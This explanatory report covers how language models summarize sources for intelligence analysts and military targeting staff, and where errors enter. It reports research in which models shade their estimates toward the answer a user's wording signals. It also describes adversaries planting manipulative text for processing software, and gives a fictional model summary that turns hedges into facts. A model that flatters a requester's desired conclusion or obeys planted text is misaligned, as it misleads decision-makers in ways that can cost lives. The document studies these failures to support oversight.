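# Oversight of Language Models in Intelligence Analysis and Military Targeting Support

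## What language models do for analysts and targeting staff

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in answer to a prompt. Intelligence agencies and armed forces use LLMs to search, translate and summarize reports, help draft assessments, and help staff choose and prepare targets for attack. A person remains formally responsible for each judgement and strike. Oversight depends on whether that person can check the model's work in the time and with the material available.

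Most of the public evidence is American, and American official names are changing. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which President Trump renamed the Department of War by executive order in 2025. A formal change also needs an act of Congress, as Vincent notes in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a defense bill with the new name in July 2026, according to AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). Another executive order, from September 2026, requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though the new term does not reflect a technical advance. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has therefore been renamed the Super Intelligence Office.

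### What the two professions produce

Decision-makers cannot sit in on a foreign cabinet meeting or inspect an enemy's missiles. *AI and expertise*, an essay that a counterintelligence analyst wrote under the pen name Martin for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, therefore describes intelligence as delegation. Leaders rely on an intelligence service both to collect information (through recruited sources, satellite photographs and intercepted calls) and to interpret it.

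An all-source analyst does the second part, combining every kind of raw report into finished intelligence, an assessment written for decision-makers. Suppose the question is whether a neighbouring army will move its missiles within a month. An intercept suggests that it will, the satellite images are ambiguous, and a human source with a patchy record denies it. The analyst has to weigh these against one another, state a judgement and their confidence in it, and make clear what remains unknown.

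Targeting staff use much of the same material more narrowly, to prepare target nominations. A nomination is a proposal, with supporting evidence, to approve a person, place or object for attack. It identifies the target and describes its location, its military purpose and the possible effects of an attack on nearby civilians. A commander, usually with a lawyer's advice, then approves or rejects the nomination.

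Doubt has different consequences in an intelligence assessment and a target nomination. "Probably" is an acceptable finding in an assessment, and a minister can act on it by waiting. A commander can wait too, but once the commander approves a strike, the doubt in the file has no further effect. If a caveat is lost between the raw report and the nomination, people can die as a result.

### How the software arrives at an answer

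An LLM writes a fragment of a word at a time. At each step it uses what it learned in training to calculate which fragments are likely to follow the text so far, and it picks one. This basic procedure does not check whether the resulting sentence is true, so a model can produce a sentence that is fluent, specific and false. The training text also does not include new intelligence, such as last night's intercepts.

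Retrieval-augmented generation supplies a model with material it lacks. Software finds relevant documents, and the model writes its answer from them. In a common design, the software cuts each report into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When an analyst asks a question, the software converts the question the same way, finds the nearest passages and inserts them into the prompt. The model can then cite each passage in its answer.

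When a language model answers from reports retrieved by a search, the analyst can check the answer against those reports. But the model receives only what the search finds. If the search misses the one report that contradicts the others, the answer will be fluent, well referenced and one-sided, and nothing in it will show that a report is missing.

### Detection models, language models and autonomous weapons

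Public argument about military AI often treats three technologies as one, and the name "Maven" adds to the confusion. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, distinguishes Project Maven from the Maven Smart System. Project Maven is a Pentagon program that began in 2017 and includes software for recognizing targets in images. The Maven Smart System is an intelligence and targeting platform that the company Palantir built, and it contains both detection models and LLMs.

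Detection models find and label objects such as vehicles in satellite pictures or drone video. Maven, for example, draws a yellow box around each possible target. The analyst who reviews a label can see it on the same screen as the picture it is based on, though some objects are hard to identify.

LLMs work mainly with text, and their output is harder to inspect. To check one sentence of a summary, an analyst may have to open several long reports, which is the work the summary is meant to save.

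Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Detection models and LLMs are not autonomous weapons, though designers could build either into one. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, as CSIS describes them, a user picks a detected target, compares the aircraft or other forces that could strike it, and orders the strike.

In March 2026, Palantir showed how detections from another company's image software could flow into Maven, where an LLM-based assistant answered questions about them. With such a link, a mistaken detection can reach a reader as a confident sentence, without the image. AI's role may also be expanding from advice to action. Humans currently take the first step, but Insurance Journal (2026), carrying a Bloomberg News report, described revised Pentagon principles that envision AI initiating action while humans monitor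 it. An LLM used in such a process would do more than advise.

An unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that LLMs make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The estimate comes from one person inside the program and does not include an error rate for either technology.

### Which tasks are in use and which are plans

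Officials have confirmed some uses, vendors' documents list others as features, and the rest appear only in demonstrations and speeches about the future.

**Translation** has the firmest evidence. According to Amazon's summary of a June 2026 speech by CIA director John Ratcliffe, the agency's analysts already use LLMs to translate material that would otherwise take hundreds of hours. Amazon sells cloud computing to the CIA. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* also lists translation and data processing among the agency's recent AI projects.

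Analysts also use language models for **search**, but the public descriptions are vague. Amazon's summary says CIA analysts use LLMs to "surface hidden intelligence", which could mean anything from a better search box to software that flags unexpected links between reports. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is also looking to AI to help analysts search its data. *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief said AI tools can speed up work that takes days or weeks. The remark was about what the tools can do, and about AI in general rather than language models specifically.

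**Summarization** seldom appears as a separate use, but it probably falls under the "repetitive tasks" in Amazon's account. On the military side, unpublished Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed describes Maven Threads, a tool for running "ad hoc analyses" on documents that users upload. Another Maven feature includes an LLM-powered library of the rules on sharing intelligence with foreign partners. The documentation shows that these features are available, but not how many users rely on them or for what.

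**Drafting** by AI is confirmed in one case and planned on a large scale. In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that in 2025 the agency used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) took this to mean that no human was involved. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) says only that the agency used AI to generate the report, and gives no details of its subject or of any human review. The difference matters for oversight because a report that nobody checked is a much bigger step than a machine draft that an analyst then checks.

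The agency plans to put AI "coworkers" in its analysis software. Ellis said they would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards (its professional rules for sound analysis). Semafor reports a two-year timetable. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. If the same model helps write a judgement and then checks it against the standards, it may miss the same problems both times.

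The evidence that analysts use language models to **generate hypotheses** is weaker. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that LLMs can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. He said they can also find patterns over time in thousands of image detections. Batir is well placed to describe what the models can do because he helped run the program, but his account does not establish how often analysts accept the models' hypotheses.

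**Answering questions about a battlefield map** was first shown to the public in a 2023 Palantir demonstration video. In it, an analyst types questions about enemy forces, receives proposed courses of action, and advances parts of the plan from the same window. The scenario was fictional and the capabilities were still planned. By 2026 news organizations were reporting that US forces had used Claude, Anthropic's LLM, through the Maven targeting platform during the war with Iran. These reports establish that the platform included an LLM, but not that staff worked in the way the video shows.

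### How many people use these tools

The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to a figure CSIS cites. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference that it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, and he linked the latest increase to the Iran war (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). These are counts of people with a Maven account or something close to it, so they include people who open the map to follow friendly units but never use an LLM.

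GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal for commercial LLMs, offers Google's Gemini and, since August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok. In remarks reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026), Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used it and about half a million use it nearly every day. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI of any kind when the second Trump administration took office. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure within days of Mazol's, and both can be correct only if they count different things.

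Neither figure measures intelligence or targeting work. The portal began as a tool for back-office tasks, and the Pentagon approved ChatGPT there for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Most intelligence reporting and target files sit on secret and top-secret networks. In September 2026, Mazol still described putting the portal's models on those networks as a future step. Maven's LLM tools already run on classified networks, so its smaller user count is more relevant.

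The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to public figures, but that count includes all types of AI. Allied services have disclosed less. Semafor reports that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was using AI in 2024, but does not specify LLMs. CSIS lists NATO allies among the users of the Maven Smart System.

### Four checks that make up oversight

Oversight of an LLM that advises people consists of checking the sources, the output, the decision, and the system over time. Any one of these checks can fail while the other three work. For example, a targeting officer might read an LLM summary of three reports that link a warehouse to rocket storage.

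Checking the sources means asking whether the raw reports are genuine, current and reliable, and whether the search found all the ones that matter. If all three reports go back to a single informant who invented the story, the warehouse will be empty even if the summary matches them exactly, the officer reads it carefully, and the software has an excellent test record.

Checking the output means comparing it with its sources. Faithfulness is the degree to which a summary states only what is in its sources. If an honest informant's report reads "possibly held rockets until spring" and the summary reads "holds rockets", an officer who sees only the summary cannot recover the missing words by deliberating longer. This can happen even when the system's overall record is good, since a tool that is right 99 times in 100 still gets one summary in 100 wrong.

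The decision can go wrong even when the sources and summary are both sound. The summary may keep every caveat, but the officer may still approve in a few seconds because the tool has been right all week. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Insurance Journal quotes Ratcliffe as telling an audience in June that "only people can decide which is the right way to go". His remark assigns the decision to people, but whether their approval is a real check depends on whether they have enough time, knowledge and freedom to decide otherwise.

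The system's performance over time needs a separate check because some faults cannbe seen in single cases. Suppose an update raises the share of summaries with a serious error from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50. An officer who reads 20 summaries a week would go from meeting an error about once every ten weeks to meeting one every two or three weeks, and could easily mistake the change for bad luck. An agency that pools the work of 1,000 such officers would see 400 errors a week instead of 100, provided that somebody finds, records and counts them. This check includes testing, logs and a named person with the power to switch the tool off.

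The Pentagon has ordered its suppliers to stop using Claude, which has powered the LLM tools in the Maven Smart System, in their work for the department after a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. Palantir describes its software as able to run on many different models, so an analyst could open the same window, type the same question and get an answer from a model with different weaknesses. Test results for the old model would be of little use in judging the new one, so Maven will soon need new tests. It has also become harder for outsiders to see who is responsible for the platform. Vincent found that Pentagon spokespersons declined in November 2026 to confirm who directs the Maven program. The office's website now names only its two most senior officials.

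## How a model turns source reports into a summary, and where errors enter

Errors can enter at each step of retrieval-augmented generation, as the system splits the reports, searches them, reads the passages it finds and writes the summary. A summary with errors reads as smoothly as one without them.

### Four reports and a fluent summary

In a fictional case, on 6 May an analyst types, "What evidence shows that the Marev tile works is an active drone workshop?" The files contain four relevant reports.

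| Date | Source and reliability | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | New informant, untested, repeating a cousin's remark | "Soldiers may have assembled drones at the Marev tile works during the winter." |
| 11 April | Satellite image, good quality | "Two covered trucks stood outside the tile works. Their loads are not visible. The army and local firms both use this type." |
| 19 April | Intercepted call, clear recording, speaker not identified | "A man named Doran tells a caller that 'the parts' will reach Marev on Friday." |
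| 2 May | Informant with a long and accurate record, who visited the site | "The owner cleared out the old kiln in late April. Displaced families now sleep there." |

"The old kiln" is the local name for the tile works. Other files mention a Major Doran, supply officer of the army's 4th Brigade, but nothing connects him to the call. The model writes:

> Soldiers are assembling drones at the Marev tile works. Satellite imagery from April confirms military truck activity at the site. Major Doran of the 4th Brigade has arranged a delivery of drone parts. The workshop remains operational.

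Line by line, this is what happened to the reports:

- "Soldiers are assembling drones at the Marev tile works." The informant reported that soldiers may have done so, and in the winter. A possibility has become a fact, and the past has become the present. The reader also does not learn that the informant was untested and was repeating a cousin.
- "Satellite imagery from April confirms military truck activity at the site." The trucks were there, but local firms use the same type, so "military" is a guess. "Confirms" is wrong as well, because the image showed nothing about drones.
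- "Major Doran of the 4th Brigade has arranged a delivery of drone parts." The model has merged the man on the phone with an officer who shares his name. It has also turned "the parts" into drone parts, though a tile works needs parts too.
- "The workshop remains operational." No report supports this. The informant with the best record found families sleeping in the building, but the search missed his report because he used the local name.

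If this text went into a target nomination, a commander would be considering a strike on a shelter described as a drone workshop.

The analyst has a fair chance of catching the errors in the first three sentences, because comparing each one with the reports exposes the missing "may", the added "military" and the wrong Doran. The families are much harder to find, since no sentence in the summary leads to the May report. An analyst who checked every line against the three retrieved reports would see that "remains operational" lacks support, but not that it is false. Only someone who knew the files or thought to search for the old kiln would discover that.

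### Splitting and searching

Splitting a report into passages can separate a claim from the note that qualifies it. If a report gives the informant's reliability on its first page and the claim on its third, the search may return only the claim, and the model then summarizes it without seeing the caveat.

Most systems keep only the few passages closest to the question. A relevant report can be left out because its author used another name, as in Marev, or because several near-copies of one report filled the available places. Similarity is also a poor guide to a document's age. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose deadline changes from 30 days to 60. Both versions match a question about the deadline almost equally well, so similarity alone doesn't show which one is in force. The paper also cites a version-tracking system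 that answered 90% of a set of version-dependent questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

### Reading what the search found

An outdated document can lead a model to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had reversed. It counted a failure only when a model answered correctly without the old guidance and incorrectly after reading it. Outdated documents flipped 30% of correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model, both fairly old open models. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test of GPT-5.5, a newer model, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

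Putting a date on the document helped little. In 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document and the question the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, and the models barely adjusted. When the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. That information is harder to supply in intelligence work. Official guidance has a successor and an end date, but nobody issues a notice when soldiers leave a tile works, so the March report carries only its own date.

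Models can also merge different people or things that share a name. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) found that models often did this when given sets of documents about several with the same name. Those models are now old, but a related fault persists in AI agents that look up records. In a simulated shop described in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), two customers matched the same search. When the lookup tool hid the second match or only included it in a count, many agents changed the record they could see, which was sometimes the wrong customer's. Showing every match reduced the errors. The design of the search tool can therefore matter as much as the model, because an agent that sees only one match may not suspect another.

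The amount of text matters too. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens (word fragments) at once, a limit called its context window. Recent models accept a million tokens or more, but they may not use everything in a long file. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested twelve models on summarizing the files of 100 civil rights lawsuits, which ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. It compared their summaries with experts' summaries using a 26-item checklist of facts such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement.

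The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%. Precision is the share of its checklist facts that matched the expert's, and recall is the share of the expert's facts that it included. True details that the expert left out also lower precision, so the score does not mean that a third of the model's facts were false. Leaving facts out was the bigger problem, since ten of the twelve models had a recall at least ten points below their precision. The models did worst on rare items such as settlements. Gemini's combined score also fell by about 10% between the shortest and longest files. When software instead went through the documents in chunks and extracted the checklist facts from each, recall was 28 points higher on average than in the leading models' summaries, so the models could evidently have found much of the missing information.

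The passages may also disagree. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) treats it as a separate type of error when sources conflict and the model presents one view without mentioning the other. Even if the search had returned the May report, the Marev summary could have left out the families.

### Writing the summary

Most false statements in summaries seem to come from mishandling the source rather than from adding outside facts. For the more capable models in *HALoGEN* (2025), the split was 83% to 17%. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) sorts errors in summaries of financial texts into ten types, and the four Marev sentences contain at least five of them: a wrong person, a confused time, a dropped qualifier, an invented detail and an unsupported inference. According to *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025), unsupported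 statements become more common toward the end of long summaries, where many reports put their conclusion.

Dropped qualifiers deserve the most attention here because intelligence reports use many qualifiers. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase or rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. Its judgements matched the average of 129 human readers better than a typical single reader's did, though the readers often disagreed with each other. Depending on the model and the task, between 12.5% and 75% of the rewrites changed the level of certainty. Most models raised it one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it.

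The radiology sentences are the closer parallel to intelligence because they record guarded observations about a single case. The rates for these sentences were lower but still substantial. Among larger models, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 19% of the paraphrased sentences and Claude Opus 4.7 changed that of 27%, usually making them sound more certain. In whole radiology reports, the smaller models altered 2% to 5% of sentences, though Belem and colleagues have not validated that measure as thoroughly.

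Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An intelligence report can easily go through that many versions as it moves from translation to summary, draft assessment and target nomination. On the scientific findings, prompts that told the models to preserve the original certainty balanced the upward and downward changes, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty.

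*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of Japanese YouTube videos and found that conversational hedges tended to disappear, while more formal expressions of doubt survived better. Intercepted calls are full of conversational hedges, so a summary can tell the analyst "Friday" when the speaker said "I think, maybe Friday".

A model may also have to choose a probability word itself, such as when it drafts a judgement. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether nine models choose words that fit known numbers. Each model received 100 sample predictions about an event, such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. It then picked one of seven phrases to describe how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another phrase to describe how certain the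 prediction was. A well-calibrated model uses stronger words for higher numbers. The models mostly made the same choices when given the same input again, but their wording often did not get stronger as the numbers rose.

The nine models did markedly worse on the certainty of the prediction than on the likelihood of the event. Analysts need that distinction because "probably, on thin evidence" and "probably, on strong evidence" call for different decisions. Giving the models the exact statistics did not fix the problem. Most of the models were small, though they included GPT-5.4. Research reviewed in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also indicates that a model's wording does not reliably reflect its internal certainty. Analysts should therefore not treat "likely" in a machine draft as a measurement.

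### How often summaries add or leave out facts

Additions are the easier error to count. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting them, publishes a ranking of how often models "hallucinate", or state something the source does not support. In late 2025 it moved to a harder test, in which models had to summarize more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens using only the text supplied. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best, with unsupported content in 3.3% of its summaries. The rate was 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, though it is far more capable in general, and above 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4.

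These rates come from Vectara's own detection model, and the company's researchers acknowledge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) that automatic detectors still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. The test also does not penalize omissions, so a model could score well by writing very little.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, asked people to rate summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models alongside human-written ones, without knowing which was which. The human summaries ranked higher in 66% to 90% of the pairings. They led by a modest 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale for faithfulness and informativeness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher for coherence. A reader who judges a summary by how well it reads is therefore relying on the quality in which models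 are strongest.

Omissions are harder to count because a missing fact leaves no passage in the summary to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. The families in Marev were hard to find for the same reason. The researchers built 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one version kept a particular fact and the other lacked it. The best existing detector they tried scored 0.64 at telling the two apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though it was told which fact to look for. An analyst would not have that information.

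The best counts of omissions come from medicine, where clinicians can check a summary against the full record. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize 25 hospital stays, then used software to identify ten possible omissions per summary. Two doctors reviewed these, and on average at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful. The true number could be higher, because the doctors reviewed only what the software found. Lin and colleagues also cite an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations.

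The balance between omissions and unsupported claims varies by task. *Faithful by Design* (2026) examined summaries of clinical trials written for different audiences and found that unsupported claims were the main fault. Explaining a trial to patients takes more paraphrase and inference than condensing a chart, so a model has more opportunities to add such claims. By the same logic, an LLM may mostly omit information when it condenses intercepts and mostly add unsupported claims when it drafts a judgement for a minister.

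There is little direct evidence from intelligence work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies, many on the use of AI with publicly available information. More than twenty listed hallucination as a concern, but only one measured it from start to finish in a working open-source intelligence system. That study found a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. The review also shows that results depend heavily on the choice of test. GPT-4o scored 91% on a multiple-choice cybersecurity exam on which human experts averaged 72%, but in a test that followed analysts' workflow, no model met the analysts' standard for describing complex attackers or writing reports.

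### When the question implies the answer

The Marev analyst asked what evidence "shows" that the tile works is an active drone workshop, rather than asking what the tile works was for. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested how such wording affects a model's conclusions.

They separate two qualities of a good analyst. "Intelligence" is the ability to reach the right conclusion from the evidence. "Integrity" is keeping the same conclusion when the only change is a hint about the answer somebody wants. The relationship between the two was not obvious in advance. A more capable model might be better at ignoring irrelevant hints. But it might also be better at noticing them, and it has more defensible methods to choose from, so it could favor one that produces the wanted answer. Training that rewards answers people like could strengthen that tendency.

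The researchers created the data themselves so that they would know the right answer. Their main dataset held monthly prices for six departments at 50 hospitals over five years, and 18 of the hospitals went through a merger. The mergers raised prices by about 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect in the other three departments. The true average effect across all six was 4.17% by the end of the period. The increases built up gradually amid seasonal swings and random shocks, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. A sound standard analysis of the whole period gives about 2%, because it includes the early months, before the increases had fully built up.

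Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI received the data and tools to run code on it. The neutral prompt began, "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger." The positive prompt began, "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger," and the negative one changed "raise" to "did not raise." Each model answered each prompt 30 times, or 15 for the Gemini models, which cost more to run. The researchers then repeated everything with the same data relabelled as shops and revenue, for 2,160 responses in all. GPT-5.2 extracted the conclusions without being shown which model or prompt had produced them, and its results closely matched a research assistant's check of 46 responses.

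Accuracy was how close a model's estimates under the neutral prompt came to the true effects. For stability, the researchers calculated (N − P) / N for each department, where N was the model's average estimate under the neutral prompt and P was its average under the negative prompt. A model whose average estimate fell from 4% to 1% would score 0.75, meaning that the negative wording had reduced its estimate by three quarters. A model unaffected by the wording would score zero.

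The most accurate models were often the least stable. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much smaller estimates of the effect when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. The positive prompt generally raised the stronger models' estimates. Newer models tended to be more accurate and less stable than older ones, and the shop data showed the same overall pattern. The prompt's wording could also affect the choice of method. Few responses allowed for the gradual build-up of the price rises, and those that did came mostly from leading models under the positive prompt, where this choice makes the effect look larger. A reviewer who saw only that analysis would find little to object to, because the choice is also legitimate.

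Allen and Peterson argue that when a user writes "I want to show," a model may present the findings charitably but should not change its estimate, even if a helpful assistant should treat the phrase as a request for the best case. Their stability measure is weak in the three departments with no true effect, where an accurate model's neutral estimate is close to zero and dividing by it can make a trivial shift look enormous. This could exaggerate the link between accuracy and instability, but it does not account for the main result, since the leading models' overall estimates also dropped sharply under the negative prompt.

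The experiment used tables of numbers, and Allen and Peterson do not claim that the same trade-off holds for less structured judgements. Conflicting reports leave at least as much room for interpretation, though, so an analyst has good reason to expect a similar effect. In a retrieval system, a question about an active drone workshop first steers the search toward passages on drones and away from one about families in a kiln, and it may then bias how the model reads the results. Asking "What is the Marev tile works used for now?" avoids both problems, though the search might still miss a report filed under another name. The analyst may not notice the slant if the question came from a commander who wanted support for a strike. Agencies that choose models by accuracy scores alone could end up with one that is more easily influenced by a question's wording.

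### Planted text in open sources

Adversaries know that intelligence services read social media, news sites and public documents, and they may plant false reports there, or text intended to manipulate the software that processes them. Even a faithful summary will repeat a false report. Manipulative text can also distort what the model writes about genuine reports.

There is little public evidence on how well intelligence systems cope with either. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested AI agents for open-source work only under benign conditions, even though other studies had documented the threat. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, describes a working system that monitors posts on X and analyses geopolitical events as they happen. The system's two main weaknesses were handling adversarial content and producing the analysis.

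## Tracing statements back to their sources

A planted story does the most damage when it seems to come from several independent sources. Suppose an adversary posts a false account of a missile convoy, a news site repeats it, and a friendly intelligence service passes the news story on. An analyst then has three documents that agree, and a language model may well summarize them as "multiple sources report". To discover that they share an origin, the analyst needs their provenance, the record of where each piece of information came from and what people or software did to it.

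Readers of finished intelligence depend on that record even more, since they cannot question the informant or replay the call. They need to know how many independent sources support a claim and how good each one is. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Britain before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Lord Butler's official review found that several key judgements about Iraq did not properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them.

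### Counting one source three times

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief when evidence arrives, shows how large the error can be. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

> new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the quality of the evidence. It is how many times more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A report with a ratio of 1 is not evidence for or against the claim. A careful eyewitness's report should get a higher ratio than one from someone repeating what a cousin said.

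In the fictional Marev example, a model's summary described a tile works as a drone workshop, although displaced families were sleeping there. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% belief that it is a workshop, which gives odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. A report that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or 43%. Each further independent report of the same quality triples the odds again.

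British analysts put such figures into words using the Probability Yardstick, a scale in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The last column of the table gives the matching term.

| Independent reports | Odds | Belief | Yardstick term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 20% | Highly unlikely |
| One | 0.75 | 43% | Realistic possibility |
| Two | 2.25 | 69% | Likely |
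| Three | 6.75 | 87% | Highly likely |

If all three reports repeat one informant, the second and third add no evidence, because they would exist whether or not the informant was right. The probability should stay at 43%. Counting the reports separately in a summary raises it to 87%, which changes the wording from "realistic possibility" to "highly likely". A commander might reasonably approve a strike based on the second phrase but not the first.

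The same mistake can hide a real threat. A single denial that is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true lowers the analyst's belief in the claim from 20% to about 8%. Counting that denial three times lowers it to about 1%.

The strength of each report matters as well as the number of reports. Three independent but weak reports, each with a ratio of 1.5, bring belief only to 46%, barely more than one report with a ratio of 3. Independence is also a matter of degree. Two informants who have never met may have read the same newspaper or been deceived by the same adversary. Analysts seldom have exact ratios, but they can still know that double counting always makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

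### What ICD 206 requires

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has required analysts to cite their sources since at least 2007. The current rules are in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which dates from 2015. ICDs are issued by the Director and bind all US intelligence agencies. ICD 206 combines four devices.

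| Device | What it contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | An endnote that identifies a source | Required |
| Source descriptor | A short account of that source's quality | Required, in the text or the endnote |
| Source summary statement | An assessment of all the sources together | Strongly encouraged |
| Appended reference citation | Background material that supports no particular judgement | Optional |

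An analyst must write an endnote whenever the text names a source or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. This rule applies to estimates, alternative views and confidence levels as well as facts. The endnote gives the source's originator, title, date, page and classification, and an identifier that readers can use to find the document. A source descriptor covers factors such as the source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information and the chance of deception. For intelligence and diplomatic reports, the analyst must take the descriptor from the original document, and must flag and justify any substantial change.

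These rules would have stopped much of the Marev summary. Its claim about soldiers assembling drones would have carried a warning that the informant was untested and was repeating what a cousin had said. ODNI requires an explanation when one source makes sense only alongside another, so the analyst would have had to explain how the phone call was connected to Major Doran, and there was no connection. The sentence "The workshop remains operational" would have had no endnote. But the rules would not have recovered the report about the families, because the search missed it and endnotes list only the sources an analyst used.

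Under ICD 206, a citation should point to "the most original source" that presents the information in a usable form, and the summary statement should explain which sources are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". An analyst who follows both rules will tell the reader when three reports come from one informant. But agencies only encourage the summary statement, which is the natural place to discuss whether sources are independent. Without it, a reader may see three correct endnotes and assume that three people reported the same thing independently.

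The directive also leaves gaps where language models are used heavily. It applies to designated types of product that an agency's analysts create and that the agency reviews and distributes externally. A machine summary that an analyst reads for their own use does not meet that definition, and a target nomination by a military staff may not either. In a crisis, or for "time-sensitive or unit-level military operations", an agency may send out an assessment without full sourcing and reissue it within 30 days, by which time a strike based on it could already have taken place.

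### What the 2024 standard added for AI

ICD 206 predates modern language models. ODNI supplemented it with a more detailed standard, ICS 206-01, which FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives* dates to December 2, 2024. ODNI (2025) added the standard to a public database the following March. It covers publicly available information, commercially available information, and open-source intelligence, which analysts derive only from those two. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 version that was not public. Its citation rules cover both generative AI and models that classify things.

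Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a blog post with a checklist, lists what an analyst must record under the standard: the tool's name, the model version and relevant settings, performance measures such as precision and recall, and the origin of the training data. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the standard's sample descriptor for generative AI. The sample includes the name of an invented platform and the full prompt, which requests a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*.

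A reader can use the version to check for the model changes described earlier, and the prompt to check for slanted questions. A performance figure is useful only if the test resembled the task, since a model's score on news articles is a poor guide to how well it handles intercepted calls.

The descriptor in the Beijing example shows what the analyst requested, but not whether the model complied or whether the *National Geographic* articles exist. To check either, a reader needs the model's answer, and running the same prompt again may produce a different one. Saving the answer is therefore as important as recording the prompt. According to Pangea Research, the standard requires agencies to keep a record for at least a year when a source changes rapidly and helped shape a product's conclusions. ICD 206 already had a similar rule, with "a chat session transcript" as one of its examples. Its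 drafters presumably had conversations between people in mind, but the wording also fits a conversation with a language model.

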